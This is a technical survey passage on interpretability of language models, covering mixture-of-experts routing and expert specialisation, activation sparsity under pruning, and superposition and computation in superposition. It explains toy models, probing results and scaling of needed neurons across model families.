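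Without some correction, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others undertrained, as Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, explain. Developers therefore often add a load-balancing penalty to the loss. For a layer with $N$ experts, the usual form is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}}=N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and one choice per token, an even split scores 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1, while sending every token to the same expert with full confidence scores 4. The penalty takes no account of meaning. Any even division of the tokens satisfies it, however arbitrary.

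### Neurons inside an expert

Herbst and colleagues asked whether neurons in experts are less polysemantic (less likely to respond to several unrelated things) than those in ordinary dense layers. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, such as "this token is a determiner", "this is inside a fraction" (in LaTeX) and "this is a function call".

Their method, k-sparse probing, measures how many neurons it takes to detect a concept. Here *k* is the number of neurons, not the number of experts. They collected about 5,000 tokens per concept, half of them examples of it, and ranked the neurons in a layer or expert by the difference between their average activations on examples and non-examples. They then trained a linear classifier on only the top *k* neurons and tested it on tokens it had not seen. The classifier's F1 score combines the share of flagged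 tokens that are examples with the share of examples that it flagged. A score close to 1 with a single neuron means that neuron tracks the concept well, while a score that rises only with 16 or 32 neurons means the concept is spread across several neurons.

With one neuron, the best experts often scored close to 1, and the dense models did much worse. Size does not explain the difference, because OLMoE-1B-7B beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family. Both have seven billion weights, but OLMoE-1B-7B uses only about one billion per token. Models with sparser routing also tended to have cleaner neurons. Mixtral, which runs two of its eight experts, did better than its dense counterparts but worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight of 128.

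Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, had found a similar trend in toy networks. These networks compressed 100 features, most of them absent from any one input, into 20 hidden dimensions and then reconstructed them. One network, the dense one, kept its 20 dimensions together, and the others divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The more experts a network had, the less it used superposition, in which features share dimensions. Features in different experts could not interfere with each other. The dense network reconstructed its inputs slightly better, though the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. The toy result supports the trend but not the claim about neurons, because features that don't overlap can still be spread over several neurons.

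The way the probing study selects results favours experts. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues report the best result from any layer and, in mixture-of-experts models, from any expert. OLMoE has 1,024 experts and OLMo-7B has 32 layers, so at *k* = 1 they choose from 1,024 candidate neurons in OLMoE but only 32 in OLMo-7B. Some of the experts' advantage could come from this larger number of candidates.

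They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it. This matches how the model works, since an expert never runs on other tokens, but it means the router had already removed many tokens that might have confused the classifier. A check by inneratom-ai suggests that this filtering matters a lot. It measured selectivity differently, by whether a neuron's strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens they received, but they looked almost as selective when the same tokens were grouped by k-means instead of by the router.

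So a good part of the apparent cleanness comes from sorting the tokens. A fairer comparison would sort the tokens for a dense model too and probe its neurons on one group at a time. The sorting still helps someone explaining a mixture-of-experts model, because the model already does it when it chooses experts. The finding may not hold for every model. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model behind the 2.9% figure for loss, the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, and inneratom-ai has not yet repeated the check there.

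### What the router sends to an expert

Lasy and colleagues studied the routing decision. A layer has far fewer experts than language has topics and constructions, so each expert has to handle many of them. The researchers called these narrow categories micro-domains and asked whether those that share an expert are related, as anatomy and diseases are, or unrelated.

To find out, they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each expert, they estimated which 20 features had the greatest effect on whether the router chose it. A language model described each feature, and k-means sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had a single domain, its 20 features would all fall into one group. If the features were drawn at random from 50 equal groups, they would fall into about 16.6 groups on average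 (50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰)). The experts' features fell into an average of 10.8 groups in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. One expert responded to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, and another to medical conditions and electronic components.

Expecting a domain to fit within one group out of 50 is strict. A medical expert's features might well fall into three groups if they covered anatomy, drugs and hospitals. But even a generous allowance for this would not explain 11 groups, and the examples are hard to fit under one heading.

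Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why experts might mix subjects. The first is that mixing unrelated subjects limits interference. Preprocessor directives and spices rarely appear in the same text, so they can share an expert's neurons without interfering with each other. Diseases and drugs often appear together, so they would be more likely to interfere if they shared neurons. This complements Han and colleagues' explanation for separate groups of neurons, which is also based on interference.

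The other reason is load balancing. If the penalty covers only a few documents at a time, and one of them is about medicine, the router has to spread the medical tokens over many experts to keep the load even. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) offer some mathematical support in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. In their simplified model, each token's vector is the sum of a part common to all tokens and a part of its own. They proved that a router that nearly minimises the penalty must ignore the common part. In a small batch, the common part can include the subject. It also changes from batch to batch, which makes it hard for the router to settle on useful directions. They suggest this is why models trained with small balancing batches lose specialisation by topic.

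Their paper also argues that because the router is linear, tokens with similar residual stream vectors get similar scores, so any pattern in the routing comes from how the model arranges those vectors. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, the word "apple" goes to much the same experts in the first layer whether the text is about everyday life or code, and the overlap shrinks in later layers as the word's vector incorporates more context. Explaining the experts is therefore at least as hard as explaining the residual stream.

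### Can one description cover an expert?

The two studies are compatible in what they find about neurons, but they disagree about whether an expert as a whole has a describable function. An expert in OLMoE has 1,024 neurons, so one neuron could respond cleanly to preprocessor directives and another to spices, even though the router sends both to the same expert. Lasy and colleagues make much the same point about the toy-model study.

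Herbst and colleagues argue that experts are readable, and that each usually performs a narrow task rather than covering a broad field. They gave a language model 20 passages in which an expert made an especially large contribution to the residual stream, and asked it to describe the expert in one sentence. A scoring model then used the description to distinguish 10 more such passages from 10 that belonged to other experts. Most descriptions scored above 0.8. For example, one expert in a late layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and one in Qwen3 deals with the administrative geography of Iran.

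Answering "yes" every time would score 0.67 on this test, so a score of 0.8 is less impressive than it looks. The passages also show each expert at its most active, when it is most likely to look like a specialist. Lasy and colleagues used a harder test, which had 15 positive passages for every 85 negative ones and did not favor passages with high activity. Their method, RouterInterp, describes an expert using the 45 features that best predict when the router will select it.

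| Basis of the description | F1 on gpt-oss-20b | F1 on OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (always answer "yes") | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages with the largest contributions, as in Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Features that predict routing (Lasy and colleagues) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

On OLMoE, 19% of the descriptions based on the largest contributions were so narrow that they scored zero. Descriptions that list many features do better but are far from a full account. For gpt-oss-20b, more than half of the passages that matched a RouterInterp description had not gone to the expert it described.

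Herbst and colleagues also checked whether experts affect the output as their descriptions predict. For each of 30 experts in OLMoE, they wrote sentences such as "We need to address the elephant in the room", in which the expert should run at the last "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so this shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. A router that used all experts equally would leave out any given expert for 87.5% of tokens, so the useful evidence is how reliably the expert ran on its own sentences.

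One of the failed descriptions suggests that an expert may have a readable function even when its topics are mixed. In 11 of the 20 passages for one OLMoE expert, the expert was completing "i.e.", so the language model wrote that it predicts the second half of common abbreviations. The expert also completed "An" as "Answers", "j" as "jungle" and "C" as "C:" in file paths. These completions would look unrelated if sorted by topic, but "finishes a word or symbol from its first characters" describes them fairly well. Lasy and colleagues likewise suggest that experts may group tokens that need the same processing, but they haven't tested this. The obvious next experiment would be to group features by what an expert does with them instead of by subject.

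### Following the path across layers

Ye and colleagues accept that individual experts are polysemantic and study a token's path, the sequence of top-scoring experts it passes through. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon takes visibly different paths in a Python type annotation, before a list, and in a clock time. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens that share a path through layers 8 to 16 tend to share a meaning, even across languages. For example, the English word "overseas" follows the same path as two Chinese words for it.

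Paths are a much finer unit than experts. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so it isn't surprising that tokens on the same path have something in common. But Ye and colleagues show that the grouping depends on more than the word itself. When they clustered tokens using only the part of the vector that the router can read, ten tokens from a cluster included 4.3 distinct tokens on average, compared with 1.1 when they used the part it cannot read. A path can therefore identify a meaning, but there are too many paths to divide the model into a manageable number of parts.

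Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested whether paths affect what Qwen3-30B-A3B writes. They forced tokens onto a path by adding a constant to the scores of chosen experts. Moving the colon of a type annotation onto the clock-time path raised the share of digits in the output from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for a random path. Concepts were much harder to control. A path built from Chinese words about religion made English religious words about seven times as likely as a random path did, but their combined probability rose only from 0.12% to 0.83%, and the generated text hardly changed. Of nine concepts, only religion and money responded strongly.

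Even these effects are partly due to the unusually high weight given to the chosen experts. The added constant gave each one about 96% of the weight in its layer, while a typical top expert gets 42%. At 42%, religious words were still 3.45 times as likely as without steering, and a random expert had no such effect. At 12.5%, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. The choice of expert therefore affects the output, but the path through the experts only weakly determines meaning.

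### Training experts to be modules

If load balancing and interference scatter a subject across experts, changing the training might keep it in fewer of them. Some earlier projects, such as FlexOlmo, trained separate experts on labelled subjects and then merged them, which requires choosing and labelling the subjects in advance. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) uses document boundaries instead, since a document usually covers one subject.

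For each document, EMO averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens and takes the experts with the highest averages as the document's pool. The router must then choose each token's eight experts from that pool. The pool's size varies randomly between documents so that the model learns to work with any number of experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min also compute the load-balancing penalty over many documents at once. Computing it over small batches, a common shortcut that OLMoE used, pushes tokens from the same document toward different experts and made EMO's training unstable.

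The researchers trained EMO and a standard model with the same architecture on a trillion tokens. Each model had 14 billion weights in total and 128 experts per layer. They then tested the models on exam questions, keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to each subject. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point in EMO and by more than ten in the standard model. With an eighth of the experts, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. These are large losses for a model that starts at 42% on four-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. With all its experts, EMO was slightly better than the standard model on these questions and slightly worse on several other tests, including two points worse on school mathematics problems.

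The two models' experts also specialised in different things. When Wang, Bhagia and Min clustered tokens by routing, the standard model's clusters corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews. The standard model's behaviour therefore results from how developers usually train, and they could train differently with only a modest drawback.

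Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, instead used a very large number of experts so that each could hold a single concept. Lasy and colleagues object that a similar design needs more experts than is compute-efficient, and more than the best open models use.

EMO's modules are easier to separate than to interpret. Knowing that a group of experts handles health questions narrows down where to look in the model, but it doesn't explain how those experts compute their outputs. The group also isn't fully independent of the rest of the model. When Wang, Bhagia and Min extracted 32 experts, trained them further and put them back, the full model improved but didn't perform as well as the 32 experts on their own.

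## How few neurons does a model use on each token?

An explanation can skip more of the network in newer mixture-of-experts models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 uses about 17 billion of its 397 billion weights on each token, or 4.3%, compared with 9.4% for Qwen3. But the model still computes an activation for every neuron in the experts it runs, as a dense model does in every MLP. Most of these activations are weak, and an explanation could skip them too if they don't matter, though how many it could skip depends on the criterion for mattering.

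### Zero, small and unimportant activations

If a neuron's activation is exactly zero, the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream, and removing it changes nothing.

Small activations complicate the count because they can add up. Suppose a thousand neurons each have an activation of 0.01 and an output vector of length 1. If the vectors all point the same way, the neurons' combined output has a length of 10. If they point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the length is about 0.3. A neuron's contribution also depends on the length of its output vector. A neuron with an activation of 0.1 and an output vector of length 30 adds more to the stream than one with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 1.

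A large activation can also seem unimportant when removed alone, because other neurons do the same job, as with the six neurons that favour a vowel after "an". Shone and Dunlap likewise find that they usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Removing neurons one at a time would therefore make a model look much sparser than it is.

Recent studies avoid this problem by removing all the weak activations together. They rank the *N* neurons in a layer by the absolute value of their activations on the current token, keep the strongest *k* and set the others to zero. If $L$ is the intact model's loss and $L_k$ the loss after this pruning in every layer, the share of neurons that the model needs is

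$$s(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\,\min\{k : L_k\le(1+\varepsilon)\,L\}.$$

The experimenter chooses both the tolerance ε and the rule for ranking neurons. A statement that a model "uses" 10% of its neurons has no definite meaning unless both are specified.

### How the exact zeros disappeared

In many early transformers, researchers could count active neurons directly, because the MLPs used the function ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which turns every negative number into exactly zero. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) found that on average only 3.0% of activations were nonzero in T5-Base, a language model from Google, and 6.3% in ViT-B16, an image classifier. Larger models had a smaller share of nonzero activations.

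These models became sparse without being trained to. Li, You and colleagues also found sparsity in networks they trained on random labels or random inputs, which contain nothing meaningful to learn. Sparsity alone is therefore not evidence that the active neurons represent anything a person could recognise.

SwiGLU removed the exact zeros, because its SiLU function is zero only when the gate value is exactly zero, which almost never happens. A gate value of −6 gives only about −0.015, but −1.28 gives −0.28, the function's lowest point. If the up value is 3, a neuron with a gate value of −1.28 has an activation of −0.84. Gerstner and Schütze point out that the gate and up values can each be positive or negative, and that a neuron sometimes has quite different functions in the four combinations.

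Most activations are still close to zero. Liu and colleagues found that the distribution of activations in Qwen3-8B peaks sharply there, and that keeping only the strongest 30% of activations raised perplexity by less than 3% in most of the models they tested. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a 3% rise adds about 0.03 to the loss, or 1.5% for a model with a loss of 2. Developers could bring back exact zeros by returning to ReLU or by keeping a fixed number of neurons active during training, but according to *Spark Transformer*, attempts to do so often make the model worse or complicate its training.

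### Larger models tolerate more pruning

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured sparsity by accuracy instead of loss. They mainly wanted to make models faster, since a computer can skip the arithmetic for neurons that don't matter.

Their pruning rule, top-*p*, keeps the smallest set of neurons whose absolute activations add up to a share *p* of the layer's total. Suppose a layer has five neurons with activations 5, −3, 1, 0.5 and −0.5, whose absolute values add up to 10. With *p* = 0.8, the rule keeps the 5 and the −3 and removes the other three, a sparsity of 60%. With *p* = 0.9, it also keeps the 1. For a given *p*, the rule keeps more neurons on tokens where activity is spread more evenly across the layer.

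For each model, Szatkowski and colleagues tried a range of values for *p* and measured average accuracy on nine standard tests, such as science questions and sentence completion. They define critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. In Google's Gemma 3 family, critical sparsity rose with model size, from 50.2% in the model with one billion weights to 58.6%, 69.5% and then 74.1% in the model with 27 billion.

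The trend is less regular elsewhere. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3B model tolerated 71.2% sparsity, more than the 7B (61.0%) or 32B (65.7%) models. Later training also matters. Gemma 3 27B tolerated 84.1% after Google trained it to follow instructions, ten points more than before. Results for a single model also varied between tests. LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right, tolerated 83% on questions about everyday physical situations but only 51% on a test of what pronouns refer to.

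### The result for Qwen3.6

Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in each token's chosen experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also report that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above the 97th percentile of its usual range or below the 3rd, and they argue that its role is easiest to describe in those cases.

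In numbers, 92.2% means keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts. But each layer of Qwen3.6 also has an always-on shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is counted. This fits a shared expert of about 512 neurons:

$$\frac{320+512}{4096+512}=\frac{832}{4608}\approx 18\%.$$

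Some of the shared expert's activations are presumably weak too, so leaving it intact keeps more neurons than necessary. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them, or about 550 per layer, to stay within the same 2.9%. This corrected share is about 1.5 times the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues' figure implies, but it is still small.

### A falling share and a rising number

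inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to its 23 open models, 17 of them dense and six with experts. In all four dense families, the share of neurons needed on each token fell as the models got larger, but the number rose.

| Family | Sizes compared | Growth in weights | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
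| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest, but a larger number of them. The smallest has about 37,000 neurons and needs 37.9% of them, or 14,000. The largest has about 1.33 million and needs 21.5%, or 286,000. The number needed rose because the total grew 36-fold while the share fell by a factor of less than two. For the number to stay at 14,000, the share would have had to fall to about 1%.

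Gemma 3 has the largest rise partly because its models cover the widest range of sizes. On average across each family's range, doubling the number of weights goes with about 1.6 times as many needed neurons in Gemma 3 and 1.2 times as many in Granite. The number of needed neurons rises with size in both families, but at clearly different rates, so extrapolating to far larger models would be risky.

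inneratom-ai is a pseudonymous group, and it announced the study on 28 November 2026 in its first post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. It has no track record to go on. However, the main pattern also follows from the measurements that Szatkowski and colleagues published a year earlier with a different pruning rule and a different test of damage. Their Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers of 6,912 neurons and needs 49.8% of them, or about 89,000. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers of 21,504 neurons and needs 25.9%, or about 345,000. The share halves, and the number nearly quadruples.

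Both studies rank neurons by the size of their activations, which probably inflates these counts. This ranking ignores each neuron's output vector and what later layers do with it. A better ranking might keep the loss down with fewer neurons, so Szatkowski and colleagues describe their sparsity figures as a lower bound.

A model's design also matters as much as its size. Gemma 3 27B needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on the 2.9% budget, compared with about 550 in Qwen3.6, a mixture-of-experts model that has more weights in total but uses only about three billion of them on each token. Mixture-of-experts models may therefore be much easier to explain one token at a time. But inneratom-ai found that the number of neurons needed also rises between two Granite mixture-of-experts models, mostly because the larger one has more layers.

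### What a 2.9% rise in loss can hide

Very different kinds of damage can produce the same average loss. If the intact model has a loss of 2, a 2.9% rise adds an average of 0.058 per token. That rise could be spread evenly, lowering the probability of every correct token by about 6%, which few users would notice. It could also fall entirely on 1% of tokens, raising the loss on each by 5.8 and dividing the probability of the correct token by about 330. If those tokens are the key steps in mathematical proofs, the pruned model has lost the ability to write proofs.

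Two ways of damaging a model can raise its perplexity equally but impair different skills. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* describes an experiment that set negative inputs to the non-linear function to zero in a small, selected group of neurons. The model became much worse at grammar. The researchers then did the same to a larger group of other neurons, chosen so that perplexity rose by the same amount. This time grammar was largely intact, but the model did worse on tests of other abilities. The experiment also shows that the negative side of the function is useful, even though activations there tend to be small.

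Long reasoning is a particular concern because errors can accumulate. Suppose pruning adds a one-in-a-thousand chance per token of a mistake that ruins the answer. A five-token answer would fail an extra 0.5% of the time, while a 2,000-token chain of reasoning would fail 86% of the time unless the model corrected its mistakes. Models do sometimes correct themselves, so only testing on long problems can show how serious this is.

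The available results are mixed. Szatkowski and colleagues pruned two versions of Qwen3-4B, an ordinary one and one that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The reasoning version deteriorated slightly less on school mathematics. It deteriorated faster on a broad test of knowledge, because pruning made its answers run past the length limit. Tigges and colleagues have a subsection on "restoring reasoning with double-negative activations", presumably those for which the gate and up values are both negative. The title implies that pruning by strength had impaired the model's reasoning, even though loss rose only modestly.

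The result also depends on which texts go into the average. testingthewaters asked Goodfire which texts it used and suggested trying gibberish, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and prompts with a new pattern that the model must learn on the spot. These are sensible additions because the behaviour that matters most for safety may rarely appear on ordinary text, in which case it would have almost no influence on average loss.

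### A small share can still be a long explanation

Even with an accurate one-line description of every neuron in Gemma 3 27B, reading the descriptions of the 286,000 neurons needed for one token would take about 800 hours at ten seconds each. For the smallest Gemma 3, which needs about 14,000 neurons, it would take 39 hours. The number of possible pairwise interactions grows faster than the number of neurons, from about 98 million pairs to about 41 billion. The next token needs a new selection of neurons, although Szatkowski and colleagues cite earlier work that found the selection fairly stable while a model writes its answer.

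An explanation of one behaviour, such as choosing a word that starts with a vowel after "an", can be much shorter because it doesn't have to preserve the whole prediction. The large neuron counts matter for the more ambitious aim of explaining everything a model does on a token, including behaviour nobody thought to ask about.

It might be possible to account for the weaker neurons as a group. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) recommends keeping only about 50 activations per layer. It finds that a neuron's strongest activations are fairly easy to interpret, while its wider range of activations mixes several meanings. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons per layer, pruning to the strongest activations badly distorted the predictions. The pruned layers' outputs were further from the originals than a constant average would have been. Training a linear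 map to correct each layer's pruned output repaired much of the damage to the predictions.

The correction's success suggests that the weak activations don't each carry separate information that the model needs. But the explanation also has to include the correction. Each token's vector in Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 entries, so a linear map between such vectors contains about 6.6 million numbers per layer.

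## Why does dense, non-linear computation resist explanation?

The linear map that repairs a pruned layer in Gemma 3 4B contains 6.6 million numbers, but each input entry has the same effect on the output whatever the other entries are. If a whole model were linear, a researcher could multiply its matrices together and look up the effect of any input on any output in a single table. SwiGLU, softmax and normalisation make this impossible because they are non-linear. In a real model, the effect of one part depends on what the other parts are doing, and it may not be clear what the parts are. Researchers have demonstrated some of the resulting problems in large models and others only in small networks built for the purpose.

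### More features than dimensions

A model in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so it cannot give each feature a neuron of its own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in networks small enough to understand completely. Each network receives a list of feature values *x*, compresses it into a shorter vector *h*, and tries to rebuild the list:

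$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b).$$

Each column of *W* is the direction that represents one feature. Suppose there are three features, each either 0 or 1, and only two dimensions. Let *b* be 0 and place the three directions 120 degrees apart. Each direction then has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others:

$$W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

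If only the first feature is active, multiplying gives (1, −0.5, −0.5), and ReLU changes this to (1, 0, 0), which matches the input exactly. If the first two are active, the result is (0.5, 0.5, −1) before ReLU and (0.5, 0.5, 0) after it, so the correct features are recovered at half strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel and the output is zero.

Whether packing is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. Let each feature be active independently with probability *p*. The total squared error is 0.5 when two are active and 3 when all three are, so the expected error is

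$$3p^2(1-p)\times 0.5+p^3\times 3=1.5p^2+1.5p^3.$$

The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third. This gives an error of 1 whenever the third feature is active, or *p* on average. Packing is therefore better when *p* is below about 46%. (If the network can use its bias to output the dropped feature's average value instead of zero, the threshold falls to one third.) The advantage of packing grows quickly as features become rarer. When *p* is 10%, its error is about a sixth of the error from dropping a feature, and when *p* is 1%, about a sixty-sixth.

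Elhage and colleagues saw the same shift in networks trained to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it arranged all five in a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stored more than two, because nothing removed the negative interference.

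Only a few well-separated directions fit in two dimensions, but many more fit in the thousands of dimensions of a residual stream. The dot product of two random unit vectors in *d* dimensions is a sum of *d* small terms, each as likely to be negative as positive. These terms mostly cancel, so the dot product typically has a magnitude of about 1/√*d*. In the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama 3 8B, that is about 0.016, so a dot product of 0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero. A set of 100,000 random directions contains about five billion pairs, and on average fewer than one pair would have a dot product with a magnitude above 0.1. For a fixed limit on this magnitude, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension, so doubling the dimension roughly squares the number of directions.

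The small overlaps still add up. When *k* features are active together in *d* dimensions, reading any one of them picks up interference of about √(*k*/*d*). In 4,096 dimensions, the interference is 0.05 for ten active features and 0.49 for a thousand, at which point it is hard to tell an active feature from an inactive one.

In the toy model the features are known in advance, but someone studying a language model sees only *h* and has to estimate the features, their directions and their number all at once. Even when the directions are known, the width needed to recover the features depends on the method. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single linear map that recovers every combination of *k* active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as *k*². A search for the sparsest combination that fits the vector can succeed with a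 width proportional to *k*, up to a logarithmic factor, but takes far more computation.

The evidence for superposition in large models is mostly indirect. Token vectors have to overlap in the unembedding matrix, because there are far more tokens than dimensions. Llama 3 8B, for example, has about 128,000 tokens and only 4,096 dimensions. In the middle layers, the main evidence is that sparse autoencoders find directions that people can interpret. Polysemantic neurons are also consistent with superposition, but they can arise without it, and researchers dispute how many of them it explains.

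### Computing with shared neurons

A layer also has to compute new features from old ones. Theorists usually study this using the logical AND of two features, as in "this text is in French *and* it is about food".

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) shows that a layer can compute far more ANDs than it has neurons. The task is to compute the AND of every pair of yes-or-no features. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, because ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) equals 1 only when both features are 1. This takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. In the paper's construction, each neuron instead adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it is active whenever at least two features in its subset are. To read off the AND of two features, one averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both. If both features are active, each of these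 neurons outputs at least 1. Otherwise most of them output 0, provided that few features are active overall.

If the limit on active features and the error tolerance are fixed, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log *m*. If the inputs are in superposition, it grows roughly as √*m*. The paper's abstract gives the larger figure of *m*^(2/3), which is also the width it uses for deep circuits, where extra layers have to clean up the interference between steps. These results describe how the number of neurons grows with *m*, and can be far from practical at ordinary sizes. The bound for inputs that are not in superposition contains the eighth power of log *m*, which is about five million for 1,000 features, or ten times the number of neurons in the obvious method.

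Hänni and colleagues prove no lower bound. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, do so for a harder task, in which the same architecture must be able to compute any chosen list of *m*′ pairs, in any order, just by changing its weights. Their argument rests on how much information the weights have to hold. With 1,000 features, each output could be any of 499,500 pairs, and specifying one takes about 19 bits. A network with 10,000 outputs must therefore hold about 190,000 bits. If each weight holds four usable bits, that is about 47,000 weights, or a square matrix connecting 217 neurons to 217 others. In general, up to constant factors,

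$$\sqrt{m'\log m'}\ \le\ \text{neurons needed}\ \le\ \sqrt{m'}\,\log m'.$$

The upper bound comes from an explicit construction that makes no errors and uses a constant number of layers. It assumes yes-or-no features and a small, fixed limit on how many are active at once. The lower bound holds even if at most two features are active at once and the network makes some errors, but converting the bound from bits to neurons assumes a fixed number of bits per weight. Hänni and colleagues' network can use fewer neurons because it always computes the same complete list of pairs, so its weights don't have to encode which pairs to compute.

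Adler and Shavit's result means that *n* neurons can store exponentially many features but can compute only about *n*²/log *n* of them. This limits how many features interpretability could have to explain, but only loosely, because the number can still grow almost as fast as the number of weights.

How much the network can compute also depends heavily on sparsity. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how wide a stored vector must be for threshold units to read the AND of every pair of features from it, assuming random feature directions. For a million features with ten active at once, their leading-order formulas give about 1,400 to 2,600 dimensions, depending on how one sets the thresholds and counts errors. With 100 active, they give about 21,000 to 29,000. A vector as wide as Llama 3 8B's residual stream would be wide enough for ten active features but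 much too narrow for 100.

All of this concerns what suitable weights could do. Experiments on small networks have given conflicting evidence about whether training finds such weights. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues presented a network that seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 separate inputs with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) showed that the architecture had accidentally mixed the inputs into the targets, and that the network's advantage came from fitting this mixture. Without the mixing, the network did no better than one that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the other 50.

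In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixture and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. This time it handled all 100 inputs about equally well. To see why the power matters, suppose ignoring half the features causes an error of 1 on each ignored feature and none on the rest, while sharing neurons causes an error of *e* on every feature. Sharing then gives the lower total loss if *e* is below 0.71 with squared errors, or below 0.84 with fourth powers.

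They then worked out how the network did it. Each input activates a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 inputs. When they copied the activations that one input produced onto the code neurons of a second input, the network's strongest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested. A description consisting of the codes and three numbers came within 13% of the trained network's loss. This explanation is about as complete as any in this field, and it shows that a computation can be understood even when its neurons are shared. But the network has one hidden layer, its inputs are known, and language models train on neither of these losses.

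Other small networks have learned different solutions. Adler and Shavit report that a later study found one of their techniques in toy networks after ordinary training. But *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a network trained on the pairwise ANDs that learned a dense circuit instead of the theory's tidy codes. Every neuron in that circuit contributes to every output.

Researchers have so far tested a consequence of the theory in language models. Every step of computing in superposition adds interference, so a deep network needs some way to remove small stray components while keeping real features. It should therefore react more strongly to a push along a single feature's direction than to an equal push along a mixture of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction on six open models with 1.7 to 9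 billion weights. They found a candidate direction for gender, for instance, by averaging the difference between the model's activations on sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated the residual stream at an early layer toward a direction and measured how far they had to rotate it before the second-to-last layer changed substantially.

The exponent used to summarise the results is 2 if the model responds to mixtures as it does to pure directions, and higher if it responds more strongly to the pure ones. It was about 2.3 for directions like the one for gender and about 2 for random directions. Under the formula used, 2.3 means that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either alone. The effect appeared in all six models, but it is small and doesn't identify any particular computation that a model carries out in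 superposition.

Superposition also makes the weights harder to interpret. The −0.5 between two features in the toy model is a by-product of packing them into two dimensions, though it looks like a rule that one should suppress the other. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes such weights as a central problem for explaining a model in general rather than on one example. On a single input, most features and their accidental connections are inactive, but a map of the whole model would include all of these connections.

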